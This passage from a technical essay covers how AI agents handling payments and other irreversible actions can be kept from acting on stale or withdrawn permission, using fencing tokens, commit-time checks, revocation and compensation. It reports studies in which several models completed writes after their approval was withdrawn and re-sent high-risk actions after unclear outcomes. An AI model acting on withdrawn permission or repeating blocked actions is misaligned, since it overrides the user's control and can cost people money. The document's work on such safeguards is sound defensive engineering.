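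antirez also proposes that clients use random tokens. Before starting work, a client writes its random token into the resource, and later it changes the resource only if that token is still there. This does stop worker A if worker B has replaced the token in the meantime. But suppose A freezes before it has written its token. B writes its own, A resumes and overwrites it, and now B's change fails while A's succeeds. For the corrected retry, that means the provider pays $480 and refuses the $408. With numbered tokens, the resource would have refused A's 33 as soon as it arrived.

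He says he finds it hard to think of a use for ordered tokens, since clients may not reach the resource in the order they got the lock. The corrected retry is such a use, because the user's later instruction has to win even when the requests arrive in the wrong order.

*The Redlock Algorithm*, an undated page on antirez's website, says both men agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them. His 2016 post is harsher, calling the token solution unrealistic.

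### When the old write arrives first

The simple rule doesn't block A until a request carrying token 34 reaches the resource. Before then, the resource has no record of 34, so it accepts token 33 even if A's lease expired long ago.

Another reader raised this under Kleppmann's post. Client 1 gets the lock and freezes, its lease expires, and client 2 gets the lock and freezes too. Client 1 then resumes and writes, and client 2 does the same after it. The tokens arrive in rising order, so the storage server accepts both writes. Kleppmann agreed that this "does look risky" and thought it would be safe for some kinds of write and unsafe for others. Consensus algorithms, which let several machines agree on one value, use similar numbers, but they also restrict what a new leader may write. He suggested that a storage system with fencing tokens might need further rules of that kind.

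Whether the gap matters depends on the effect. If both workers replace the whole contents of a file, B's version overwrites A's and the damage may be small, but two payments add together. Suppose that attempt 1 leaves its queue early and commits at 31 s. The provider has received no token higher than 33, so it pays $480. At 32 s the corrected request arrives with token 34, and the provider pays another $408. Both requests pass the check, and the supplier receives $888 in total.

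The reader proposed fixing this by having each new token also carry the number of the oldest unreleased lock. The resource would then refuse the new holder if the old one had already written. In the invoice example, it would reject the $408 request after paying the $480 one, so the agent would at least not pay twice. Kleppmann found the idea plausible but wanted a formal proof.

A server can also check a Chubby sequencer against the lock service's own data. This narrows the gap, because Chubby records the new holder before that holder's first request reaches any server. Some gap remains because the check and the write happen in different systems, and the lock can change hands after the check but before the write.

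### Register, read, then act

In Hazelcast's own example, the second client passes its token to the external service soon after it gets the lock, and the service rejects the first client's write afterwards. An agent can make this a separate step that comes before everything else:

1. Register: the agent sends token 34 for invoice 1042, without a payment. The provider sets H to 34, unless H is already higher, and confirms.
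2. Read: the agent asks the provider for every payment made for this invoice, whatever the amount.
3. Act: if there is no payment, the agent sends the $408 with token 34. If the $480 has gone out, it recovers the extra $72 instead.

The read in step 2 is final, in the sense that an empty result can't later turn out to be wrong. This is an inference from the rule, and it needs two assumptions. First, the provider processes registrations, commits and reads for one invoice in a single order, and each read reflects everything earlier in that order. Engineers call such a read strongly consistent. Second, every commit checks the token as part of the same step. Attempt 1's commit can then fall in only two places:

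- It comes before the registration. It is then also before the read, so the read shows the $480.
- It would come after the registration. H is then at least 34 and never falls, so the provider refuses token 33 whenever it arrives.

So once the agent has registered token 34, attempt 1 can no longer commit if it hasn't already, whether its request was lost or is only late.

Li's Proposition 1 still holds because it applies to an agent that only checks. Registering a token is a write that changes how the provider will handle the old request.

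The agent has to register before it reads. If it reads at 40 s and registers at 41 s, attempt 1 can commit in between. The read also has to come from the provider's main record, because a copy that lags by two minutes could omit a payment that committed just before the registration. The provider can remove both risks by returning the list of payments in its reply to the registration.

The registration can time out, but the agent can safely repeat it, since setting H to 34 a second time changes nothing. If the provider replies that H is already 35, something has replaced this agent's request, and the agent should stop.

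### The $408 correction

The corrected retry now has a solution that doesn't depend on which request arrives first. Suppose the agent registers 34 at 31 s, reads straight afterwards, and if it finds no payment sends the $408, which commits at 32 s. The result depends on when attempt 1 reaches the provider's check:

| Attempt 1 reaches the check | Simple rule | With registration at 31 s |
|---|---|---|
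| 30.5 s | Pays $480, then $408, so $888 | Pays $480. The read shows it, and the agent recovers $72 |
| 31.5 s | Pays $480, then $408, so $888 | Refuses the $480 and pays $408 |
| 90 s | Pays $408 and refuses the $480 | Pays $408 and refuses the $480 |

In the top row, the wrong amount still goes out. No token can prevent that, because the payment was complete before the agent told the provider about the correction. But the agent does avoid adding a second payment to it.

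The $408 request may also time out. If the user still wants $408, the agent resends it with token 34 and the same idempotency key. If the user changes the amount again, the agent registers token 35 and uses a new key.

A reliable cancellation would have much the same effect, but it has to identify the request it stops. Registering 34 also covers copies of attempt 1 that the agent doesn't know about, such as one its SDK resent at 25 s.

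### Epochs in running systems

Chubby uses the same kind of number to protect itself. One of its servers acts as master, and if it fails, the others elect a replacement. The new master first picks a new epoch number, which clients must send with every call. It rejects calls with an older number, so it never acts on an old packet meant for its predecessor, even if both masters ran on the same machine. The gap described above doesn't arise, because the server that checks the number also chose it, before handling any calls. Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, has a similar rule for its transactional producers, the programs that write messages to it. A restarted producer gets a higher epoch, and Kafka refuses writes from the earlier instance.

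When Chubby's master rejects a call for having an old epoch, it sends the client the new number, and the client retries with it. This is harmless because the epoch only has to separate old packets from new ones, and the client is still allowed to make calls. Doing the same with payments would make the fencing token useless. If the provider refused token 33 and told worker A to use 34, and A's harness automatically resent the $480 payment with 34, the provider would accept it. A stale worker should stop when its token is refused, and only the software that assigns the work should issue new tokens.

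### Ownership epochs for agents

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies this to programs that write and change code. Each piece of work has an ownership epoch, and reassigning the work to a different worker starts a new one. In one example, a job has been reassigned from worker A to worker B, but A has not been notified. A is still running and behaves correctly given the information it has, so only an epoch check at the protected target stops its outdated change.

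Worker B's change carries the current epoch, but it must still pass the normal checks before the target accepts it. Likewise, token 34 shows only that the $408 request is the newest, not that the amount is right or that the user has approved it.

In Jarmak, the worker makes a new attempt at the same piece of work after a retryable failure, while a reassignment opens a new epoch. This suits the plain retry, because the shared idempotency key already prevents a second payment. The corrected retry needs a new epoch even though the same agent sends both requests. A harness should therefore open a new epoch whenever the request's contents change or the work passes to another worker.

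The harness then needs a safe place to keep the counter. If the counter is part of the state that a checkpoint restores, the harness can issue token 34 again after a crash, giving two different requests the same number. Kleppmann notes that a counter on one machine is lost if the machine fails and that counters on several machines go out of sync, so issuing tokens reliably probably requires a consensus algorithm.

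It would be easier if the provider issued the tokens itself. antirez remarks that a store able to check rising tokens could also hand them out. A payment provider could offer a call that raises H for invoice 1042 by one and returns the result. The new number would take effect as soon as it was created, so the agent wouldn't have to register it separately. But the provider would have to restrict this call to the software that assigns the work. Otherwise a stale worker could make the call and get the highest number, and the provider would accept its request instead of the newer attempt's.

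Each invoice also needs its own token counter. If one counter covers the whole account, a payment of invoice 1043 with token 34 makes the provider refuse a legitimate payment of invoice 1042 that still carries token 33. Separate counters work only if every worker identifies the invoice in the same way. If one worker registers "1042" and another pays "INV-1042", the provider keeps two counters, and a newer token under one name doesn't block an older attempt under the other.

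If the provider doesn't check tokens, a team can route every request through a gateway, a program that stores H and refuses requests with old tokens. The gateway can stop worker A's payment at 90 s if A hasn't sent it before then. It can't stop attempt 1 of the invoice example, which passed the gateway at about 1 s and has been in the provider's queue ever since, so what happens to that attempt depends on the provider.

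A gateway can reject only the requests that pass through it. If worker A has its own login for the payment account, it can pay without going through the gateway. So can a colleague who uses the provider's website, or an older script that was never updated to use the gateway. For fencing to work, the team has to close those routes or make each of them check the same counter.

### A refused token and an effect that already happened

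Suppose the agent's SDK sends attempt 1 twice, with token 33 both times. The first copy pays $480 at 20 s. The second arrives at 95 s, after the agent has registered token 34, and the provider refuses it as out of date. This refusal shows only that the second copy had no effect, so the agent would be wrong to conclude that the $480 was never paid.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, build their design around this distinction. They study agents that share a budget and pass parts of it to one another. In their example, a coordinator has permission for two payments and delegates one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator times out, assumes A is dead, and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share, and then A's payment goes through. The agents have made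 three payments with permission for two, although no single allocation exceeded the budget.

A fence at the gateway would block a new request from A, but A's payment may already have passed through. Zhu and Wang therefore prove separate results for new requests and for those already accepted. Once the gateway has installed a higher epoch, it accepts no new request from the older epoch. A request that it accepted before the fence may still finish afterwards, so that request's budget has to stay reserved until there is proof of what happened. A timeout, an expired lease or a worker that seems to be dead doesn't count as proof.

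The proof can be either a success receipt, which shows that the payment happened and what it cost, or a no-effect certificate, which shows that the gateway never accepted this request and that the higher epoch now in place prevents it from ever doing so. The gateway can issue the certificate only after installing the fence.

When an agent's software recovers from a crash or timeout under this design, it asks the gateway about the exact request and then does one of the following:

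- If it gets a success receipt, it records the amount as spent.
- If the gateway installs a fence and returns a no-effect certificate, it makes the amount available again.
- If it gets neither, it keeps the amount reserved and asks again later, or an administrator writes the amount off permanently.

The middle case is another form of the register-and-read procedure. In the procedure above, the provider checks the epoch at the commit, so attempt 1 has either paid or never will. Zhu and Wang's gateway checks it on acceptance, so attempt 1's payment may also have been accepted but not finished.

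Suppose the user has allowed the agent to spend at most $500. While the outcome of the $480 payment is unknown, only $20 is available, so the software can't send the corrected payment of $408. If a no-effect certificate arrives, the full $500 is available again. If a receipt arrives instead, the agent has to recover the $72 difference. The agent therefore has to wait for an answer about attempt 1, even if the model tries to pay sooner.

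Zhu and Wang tested the design by describing it in TLA+, a language for formally specifying systems, and having a program search all its possible states up to a fixed size. They also wrote a second, independent explorer in JavaScript, and ran two processes with a small database, crashing them at chosen points. The agents never exceeded the budget in any sequence tried, and the sequences included retries, duplicate messages, network splits and payments that finished late. The tests also caught versions that Zhu and Wang had broken on purpose, including one that returned the budget after a timeout.

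These are good tests of the logic, but they involved no commercial language model or real payment provider, so they can't show how many providers could meet the assumptions the proofs depend on. Those assumptions are that the gateway handles every route to the effect, that it keeps acceptances and fences in one order, and that its receipts and certificates are true.

If a receiver issues receipts but can't recognise a repeated request, Zhu and Wang say the software must not release the budget after an unclear outcome, so the money may stay locked for good. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, they say the accounts will add up but may not match what the agent actually spent.

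## Revoking the permission behind a pending request

A provider with no field for a fencing token still needs someone's permission before it moves money, and the user can withdraw that permission. Whether this stops attempt 1 depends on when the provider checks the permission.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of check. With acceptance-time authorization, the provider checks permission when it takes responsibility for the request, and a later withdrawal doesn't affect a request it has already accepted. With commit-time authorization, the provider checks permission when the effect becomes durable. The provider in the invoice example accepts attempt 1 at 1 s and commits it at 90 s:

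| When the user withdraws permission | Provider checks at acceptance | Provider checks at commit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 s | No payment | No payment |
| At 60 s | Pays $480 at 90 s | No payment |
| At 95 s | Has already paid $480 | Has already paid $480 |

By 60 s, attempt 2 has already paid. If permission is checked at commit time, withdrawing it therefore leaves the supplier with $480 instead of $960 in the plain retry, and with $408 instead of $888 in the corrected retry. If permission is checked only at acceptance, withdrawing it changes nothing. The agent's software can't change when the check happens.

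The withdrawal must also be narrow. If one approval covers invoice 1042 for any amount, withdrawing it blocks a pending $408 payment. If the agent's only permission is its login to the payment account, withdrawing it also blocks payments on every other invoice.

Confirmation that the approval was withdrawn doesn't show whether the $480 had already gone out. If the approval is checked at commit time, the agent can find out by withdrawing the approval and then reading the list of payments. It sends the $408 only if the list is empty. The agent would follow the same procedure after registering a fencing token, and the same conditions apply.

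### Access tokens and work already admitted

An agent usually proves its permission with an access token, a string that an authorization server issues and the provider accepts. OAuth is the common standard for issuing these tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way for software to tell the authorization server that it no longer needs a token. Under RFC 7009, the server invalidates the token immediately and nobody can use it again, although in practice some servers may learn of this later than others.

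Revoking a token prevents its next use. Attempt 1 used its token at 1 s. If the worker that moves the money at 90 s doesn't check the token again, revoking it at 60 s has no effect on the payment. But the revocation would stop a new request the agent makes with that token at 61 s, including a legitimate one for $408.

Even a second check may not help if the token is self-contained, meaning that it carries its own permissions, expiry time and signature. *AgentCap* (2026) describes such tokens for agents. A verifier can confirm the signature without contacting the issuer, which saves a message, but a revoked token then looks the same as a valid one. If the token lasts an hour, a worker that checks only the signature and expiry at 90 s will still pay. The gateway in *AgentCap* therefore also checks for revocation before execution.

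*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's existing tokens and makes the user log in again. This suits a stolen account but, like narrower revocations, it can't stop a payment that has passed its last token check.

### Five conditions at commit

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what a commit-time check should cover. A live approval is only one of five conditions:

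| Condition | For the $480 payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The user's approval of this payment | The user withdraws it |
| Current premises | The supplier's bank details are those the user saw | The supplier changes its account |
| Completed dependencies | The bookkeeper has finished a required review | The review is still open |
| Exact effect | Payee, amount and invoice match the approval | The request names another invoice |
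| Eligible path | Attempt 1 may still proceed | Someone has cancelled it or a newer epoch has replaced it |

As with a fencing token, the provider has to test all five in the same step as the payment.

All five must also hold for one and the same approval. Suppose the first approver accepts the payment while the supplier's bank details are at version 7. The details change to version 8, a second approver accepts the payment with the new details, and then withdraws. The first approval is still live, but for the old account. A program that tests each condition separately finds a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current details (the second), so it pays into an account that nobody currently approves. The two rules differ in the order of their quantifiers:

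- Required: there is an approval J such that, for every condition c, J meets c.
- Too weak: for every condition c, there is an approval J that meets c.

The required rule still allows payment on a valid alternative approval. If the second approver hadn't withdrawn, the provider could pay on the second approval alone, even though the first was out of date.

### An unchanged record and a withdrawn approval

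Many services protect writes with a version number. The caller reads a record at version 7 and sends its change on the condition that the record is still at version 7. Web services express this condition with the If-Match header. The check detects changes to the record itself, but approvals are often stored in a different system. Withdrawing approval for a payment there leaves the record at version 7, so the check passes and the payment goes through.

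Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate approval and ticket services. Five models each prepared the same kind of ticket update three times per case, and the test program then withdrew the approval while leaving the ticket alone. All 15 runs in each cell ended the same way:

| What the software checks | Withdrawal before the check | Withdrawal after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version, in the same step as the write | Update applied | Update applied |
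| Both services, read again by the client before writing | Update refused | Update applied |
| A single-use reservation, consumed with the write | Update refused | Update refused |

The last row needs cooperation between the services, because the ticket service can't lock the approval service's database while it writes. For the invoice, the steps would be as follows:

1. The worker sends the approval service the exact payment and the version of the invoice record.
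2. The approval service checks that the approval is still live. It issues a reservation that names the payment and the version, with an expiry time and a one-time number.
3. The payment service compares the reservation with the request and its own record. In one transaction, it makes the payment and marks the number as used.

The approval service refuses to issue a reservation once the user has withdrawn permission, but an existing reservation stays valid until it expires. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service's check. For a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to 0.1 s, the maximum is 10.2 s.

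The worker should therefore get the reservation as late as possible. If it gets a two-minute reservation at 1 s, the withdrawal at 60 s comes too late. If it instead asks for a two-second reservation at 89 s, the approval service refuses.

Very short reservations can expire before a busy machine uses them. With sixteen workers sharing one client process, half the reservations waited 342 ms or more before use, and almost none of those lasting 100 ms led to a completed write. Giving each worker its own process cut the typical wait to about 21 ms. Reservations lasting 100 ms then worked 95.5% of the time on a single cloud machine when the workers wrote to different records.

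### Evidence from products and agents

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all with fixes, for three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In twelve, the product did something the approval never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, for example the contents of an approved script.

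Only one of the 17 advisories closely resembles attempt 1. In that case, OpenClaw ran an already queued action after the owner had tightened the policy that allowed it. The fix checks the policy when the gateway delivers the action to the machine that will run it, so a small gap remains before the action runs. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and none of them shows how often such failures happen.

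In a coding study, agents fixed two old bugs in a Python library, tested the fix and tried to publish it to a production repository. After the agent had read its permission to publish, a release service withdrew that permission without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four runs with a withdrawal. When the service checked only that the repository hadn't changed, it applied all twelve writes despite the withdrawn permission. When it also checked the permission in the same step as the write, it applied none of them, but still applied all twelve writes from runs with no withdrawal.

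The twelve-to-zero result follows from the design, since a service that never checks permission can't refuse a request for lacking it. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In eleven of the twelve runs, they published to a staging area they had separate permission to use, and in the other they stopped. The staging area was mentioned in the release instructions, so this doesn't show that agents find safe alternatives on their own.

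A second study tested whether telling the agent about a change is enough. Its 18 tasks involved writes to local services, and the instructions allowed a write only while its approval and conditions still held. After the agent had started, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each cell the agent finished with an unauthorized write. Fable's provider declined many of the requests to Fable, so that row covers only the runs Fable answered.

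| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Notices work well when they arrive before the agent sends its request. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. Similarly, the agent can learn of the withdrawal at 60 s, but attempt 1's request is already in the provider's queue.

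These checks are fast enough to be practical. CommitGate, the program that selects a complete approval, added 0.17 to 0.63 ms to the typical admission time compared with a direct authorizer. Both versions used the same policy, reservations and final check, so the added time comes from CommitGate's signed claims and selection step and excludes the time needed to check at commit. The complete path through both services took about 47 to 57 ms.

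### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro proved the rule's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs depend on several conditions outside the agent's control:

- The policy lists every fact that matters. If it omits the supplier's bank details, the payment can go to a changed account.
- Every payment passes through the final check, and the check and the payment are one step.
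- The services that report approvals and versions report them truthfully and never reuse an approval's identifier.

The proofs cover a model of the design, and they don't show that the Python services implement it correctly or recover properly from a crash. The tests of real services withdrew approval only before the reservation existed. Only a scripted test with a simulated clock withdrew approval while a reservation was active, and it confirmed that the reservation stays usable until it expires.

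For a payment through an outside provider, the second condition is the hardest to meet because the team's gateway can't check attempt 1 again once it is in the provider's queue.

### When the tool changes under a pending call

An approval can also stop matching a request when the software that carries out the request changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's tool server. If a request doesn't specify visibility, version 1.4 creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. If an agent prepares such a request for version 1.4 and an operator rolls the server back to 1.3 before the request is approved, the unchanged request will create a public repository.

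Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool may carry out a call when the model forms that call. The record can include one successor version whose effects someone has checked in advance. Later decisions can remove a version from the record but never add one, so an old call can't gain permissions it didn't start with.

Kim and Kang also distinguish two cut-off points for revocation. Revoking permission before the gateway admits a call prevents the call from starting. After admission, revocation can stop the call only if the system has a final guard, which checks permission again immediately before the call takes effect. Permission for attempt 1 is withdrawn at 60 s, between these two points, so only a final guard at the payment provider could stop the attempt.

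In local tests, the guard added about 0.3 ms to a typical call. It stopped the call before the effect in all 20 runs where the route switched to another version after admission. Those runs changed the route but not the permission, so they support the mechanism without directly testing a late withdrawal of permission.

### One confirmation, two single-use tokens

A single-use token doesn't prevent a double payment if an agent that times out can get another one. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds under a single-use token, but the reply is lost, so the agent asks for another token. If the service records only which tokens have been used, it issues a new one and the second transfer goes through.

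One study gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of unclear outcome, for 10,152 runs in total. The models proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart.

Their system, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's confirmation instead of the token. A ledger holds one record for each combination of action and confirmation, and a repeated request gets the existing record back. Each permitted use moves through three states:

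1. Issued: the user's confirmation allows the action, and nobody has used it yet.
2. Prepared: the ledger has reserved this use for one execution and given it a fixed idempotency key. The software then sends the request.
3. Committed: the provider has returned a receipt with the same key.

A crash between the last two states leaves the use marked Prepared, and the software retries with the same key. CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, and so did an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the stored state, whatever form the token takes. The provider also has to honour the key, because duplicates came back in a control test where it didn't.

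CapLease can revoke a use only while it is Issued. Attempt 1 becomes Prepared before it leaves the agent's machine at 0 s, so revoking it at 60 s is too late, and recovery continues with the existing key. This works for the plain retry. It doesn't work for the corrected retry, because the new amount makes it a different action with its own confirmation and key, so the ledger would permit both payments.

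The ledger also has to recognise a reworded request as the same action. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules merged none of another 324 pairs, in which the two requests had different effects.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A strict check at commit will sometimes block a payment that is still valid. If the bookkeeper adds a note to invoice 1042 while attempt 1 is pending, the record moves from version 7 to version 8, and a version check blocks the payment although nothing relevant has changed.

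Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They paired changes that made an action unsafe with harmless ones, and inserted each change just before the write. Every guard in the table stopped all the unsafe writes that the written conditions covered. The authors then added five hazards that the conditions left out:

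| What the guard checks | Harmless changes it blocked | Tasks completed safely | Extra hazards it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Whether this record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Whether the written conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% | 5 of 5 |

Checking the conditions directly completed about twice as many tasks safely as checking the version, but it protected only against hazards that the listed conditions covered. It missed, for example, an approval that had expired after the agent read it. The version check caught this because the expiry also changed the record.

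The harm from refusing too much depends on the action. Blocking an invoice payment delays it until someone approves it again, while missing a withdrawn approval sends out $480 that the agent may not get back. For payments, it therefore makes sense to write down the conditions, add a version check on the approval, and leave notes and other unrelated fields out of both. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks limited to the facts behind each action let through all nine harmless cases and refused all six unsafe ones. Checks that reacted to any change in the service refused all fifteen.

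Zheng, Long and colleagues also tested a permission check that ran in a separate system just before the write. Revocations that landed between the check and the write led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of all runs. Since 9.1% is one in eleven and the benchmark had eleven conditions, the write probably went through every time a revocation landed between the two. When the changes came at random moments, the rate of unsafe writes was at most 0.5%.

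The harness should record the version number itself when the model reads a record. When the guard relied on the number the model had written into its request, 4.9% of replayed decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models wrote a version they hadn't seen that happened to match the changed record. When the guard used the number the harness had recorded at the read, no replayed decisions led to an unsafe write.

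The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. In a test with four small open models, where repeating the blocked action was never safe, the models tried it again after 48.2% of refusals that gave only a version change as the reason and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. With the current record attached, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. A provider that refuses attempt 1 at 90 s should therefore report that the user has withdrawn approval for the $480, since a bare "version conflict" may lead the agent to fetch the new version and send the payment again.

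## When the provider has accepted an action that cannot be recalled

If the provider has accepted attempt 1 and won't check it again, the caller's remaining options depend on how far the request has progressed, the rules of the bank or mail service that has it, and whether a later action can offset the effect.

### The route of the $480

The invoice example has treated the provider as one company, but a payment usually passes through several. Suppose the agent's team runs a gateway that forwards requests to a payment company. The payment company instructs its bank, and that bank instructs the supplier's bank:

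| Who has the $480 request | From | Last moment to stop it alone | What stopping it takes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 0 s | 1 s, when it forwards the request | The payment company's help |
| Payment company | 1 s | 88 s, when it instructs its bank | The bank's help |
| Payment company's bank | 88 s | 90 s, when it carries out the instruction | Its agreement, and a cancellation at the supplier's bank |
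| Supplier's bank | 90 s | 95 s, when it accepts the payment | Its agreement, and a mistake of a kind the law recognises |

Registering fencing token 34 at the gateway at 31 s doesn't stop attempt 1, which the gateway forwarded 30 seconds earlier. The token could stop attempt 1 only if the gateway passed it on and the payment company checked it before instructing its bank at 88 s.

A cancellation has to follow the same route as the payment, because the agent has no account with either bank. A cancellation sent at 31 s has 57 seconds to reach the payment company before the company instructs its bank. By 89 s the company has already done so, and a cancellation sent then has to overtake the payment.

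### Bank transfers before and after acceptance

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers and businesses' payment orders (instructions to a bank to pay someone). All 50 states have adopted it in nearly the same form, according to a legal alert on Mondaq, a website that republishes articles by law firms. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) contains New York's version of Section 4A-211, which covers cancellation.

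Before the bank accepts an order, a cancellation works if it arrives in time to give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. The two seconds in the example would hardly be enough. If the bank and the sender have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it too, unless the bank waives that requirement. Software that can pass the procedure for payments but not for cancellations may be unable to stop its own order.

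After acceptance, a cancellation needs the bank's agreement or a rule of the transfer system that allows it. If the bank has already instructed another bank, someone must cancel that second order as well. Once the supplier's bank has accepted, cancellation is possible only if nobody authorized the payment or if a sender's mistake produced one of these:

- a duplicate of an order the sender had already issued
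- a payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it
- a payment of more than the recipient was entitled to

In the plain retry, the payment company issues the order for attempt 2 first, so the order for attempt 1 is the duplicate. In the corrected retry, the $480 payment is more than the $408 the supplier was entitled to. If the supplier has already received the $408, it probably had no right to any of the $480. Even then, a duplicate doesn't give the sender an automatic right to the money, because the bank has to agree or a system rule has to apply. If the cancellation succeeds, the supplier's bank can recover the money from the supplier only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows.

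If a bank agrees to cancel a payment order after accepting it, the sender is liable for the bank's resulting losses and legal fees, even if the cancellation fails, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

An amendment counts as cancelling the original order and issuing a new one at the same moment. If the sender amends $480 to $408 before acceptance, only the order for $408 remains, and the two are never valid at once. The corrected retry needs this, but the agent can use it only if the payment company offers amendments.

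The second provision limits how late an order can take effect. An order lapses if the bank hasn't accepted it by the end of the fifth banking day after its execution or payment date. This enforced limit makes waiting a sound strategy, but five banking days is a long wait for one invoice. The limit also covers only orders that have reached the bank. A request in the payment company's queue may not have become a payment order yet, and the company could still issue one next week.

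### Email after the "OK"

Email has a much simpler rule. Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Klensin (2008) sets out in *RFC 5321*. The sending server transmits the text of the message and waits for a reply code, which determines who is responsible for the message:

| Reply after the text | Who is responsible | Can the receiving server still deliver it? | What the sender can do |
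|---|---|---|---|
| Success (2xx) | Receiving server | Yes, now or on a later try | Wait for a failure notice, if one comes |
| Temporary error (4xx) | Sender | No | Send it again or report the failure |
| Permanent error (5xx) | Sender | No | Ask the user before trying that server again |
| None | Unclear to the sender | Possibly | Risk a second copy or risk no delivery |

After either kind of error reply, the receiving server must not try to deliver the message again. The attempt is therefore over and had no effect there, so a retry is safe without an idempotency key.

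After a timeout, the sender can't tell whether the provider accepted the action. For example, a receiving server may accept an email and send its "OK", but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The receiving server is now responsible for delivering the message. The sending server has no record of a success, so it keeps the message in its queue and sends it again. The recipient gets two copies, even though both servers followed the protocol.

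Every SMTP server must support nine commands, none of which withdraws a message the server has accepted. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft replacement for the 2008 standard, describes the success reply as "a formal handoff of responsibility". An older rule, reproduced in *Reliable Mail Receipt* (Connected: Internet Encyclopedia), forbids a server to lose an accepted message for reasons such as a later crash. This rule also protects a message that the agent no longer wants sent.

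An accepted email can be delivered long afterwards, because a server keeps trying when delivery fails temporarily. The 2025 draft uses three days as an example of how long a server might try before it returns a message as undeliverable. If the server can deliver a message to only some of its recipients, it must still reply "OK" and then report the others in a separate email, so an agent that reads only the reply will miss the partial failure.

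### Voiding and refunding a card payment

Card payments usually have two steps. In the authorization, the customer's card issuer approves an amount and sets it aside. In the capture, the merchant asks for the money. Suppose the supplier collects its invoice by card. Its own agent authorizes $480 and then learns that the amount should be $408:

| Stage | What the supplier's agent can do | What the customer sees |
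|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Void the authorization and start again | A hold that disappears |
| Authorized | Capture only $408, if the processor allows it | A payment of $408 |
| Capture sent, no outcome yet | Wait for the outcome | A payment that may or may not go through |
| Capture settled | Refund $72 | A payment of $480, then a refund |

A void releases money that hasn't moved, while a refund is a separate payment in the other direction that takes time and can itself fail. If the agent loses track of an authorization, the hold eventually expires, but a capture that has settled stands until someone refunds or disputes it. Only the merchant's side can void or refund, so an agent that pays as a customer has to ask the merchant.

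### Sagas and compensation

A refund is a form of compensation, which is a new action that offsets an earlier effect. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem based a recovery method on compensation in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga splits a long job into steps that each commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps it has completed, normally in reverse order.

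Other people and programs can see and act on each step as soon as it commits. A supplier that receives $480 may ship goods before the refund request arrives, and the refund doesn't bring the goods back. Even when the amounts balance, both payments and the refund remain in the records, and the user was without the money until it was refunded.

Compensation can also fail. It needs its own permission, and a refund request can time out just as a payment request can, leaving it unclear whether the refund went through. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a new problem of missing evidence, and their software doesn't mark the original action as undone.

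It is especially risky to compensate while the original request is still pending. The following sequence starts with the corrected retry:

| Time | Event | What the supplier has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends a payment of $480 | $0 |
| 30 s | The request times out, and the user corrects the amount to $408 | $0 |
| 31 s | The agent asks the payment company to reverse the $480. The company finds no such payment and replies "nothing to reverse" | $0 |
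| 32 s | The harness records the $480 as undone | $0 |
| 33 s | The agent pays $408 | $408 |
| 90 s | Attempt 1 commits | $888 |
| 91 s | A late confirmation arrives, and the agent asks the supplier to refund $480 | $888 |
| 121 s | The refund request times out, and the agent sends it again with a new key | $888 |
| 150 s | The supplier's system carries out the first refund request | $408 |
| 180 s | It carries out the second | −$72 |

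The user has now paid $888 and received $960, and the supplier has lost $72 on an invoice that should have brought in $408.

The agent wrongly took "nothing to reverse" as proof that attempt 1 had ended, and it gave the repeated refund request a new key. The supplier could have prevented the second refund by linking each refund to a particular payment and never refunding more than the amount paid.

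### Keeping the point of no return late

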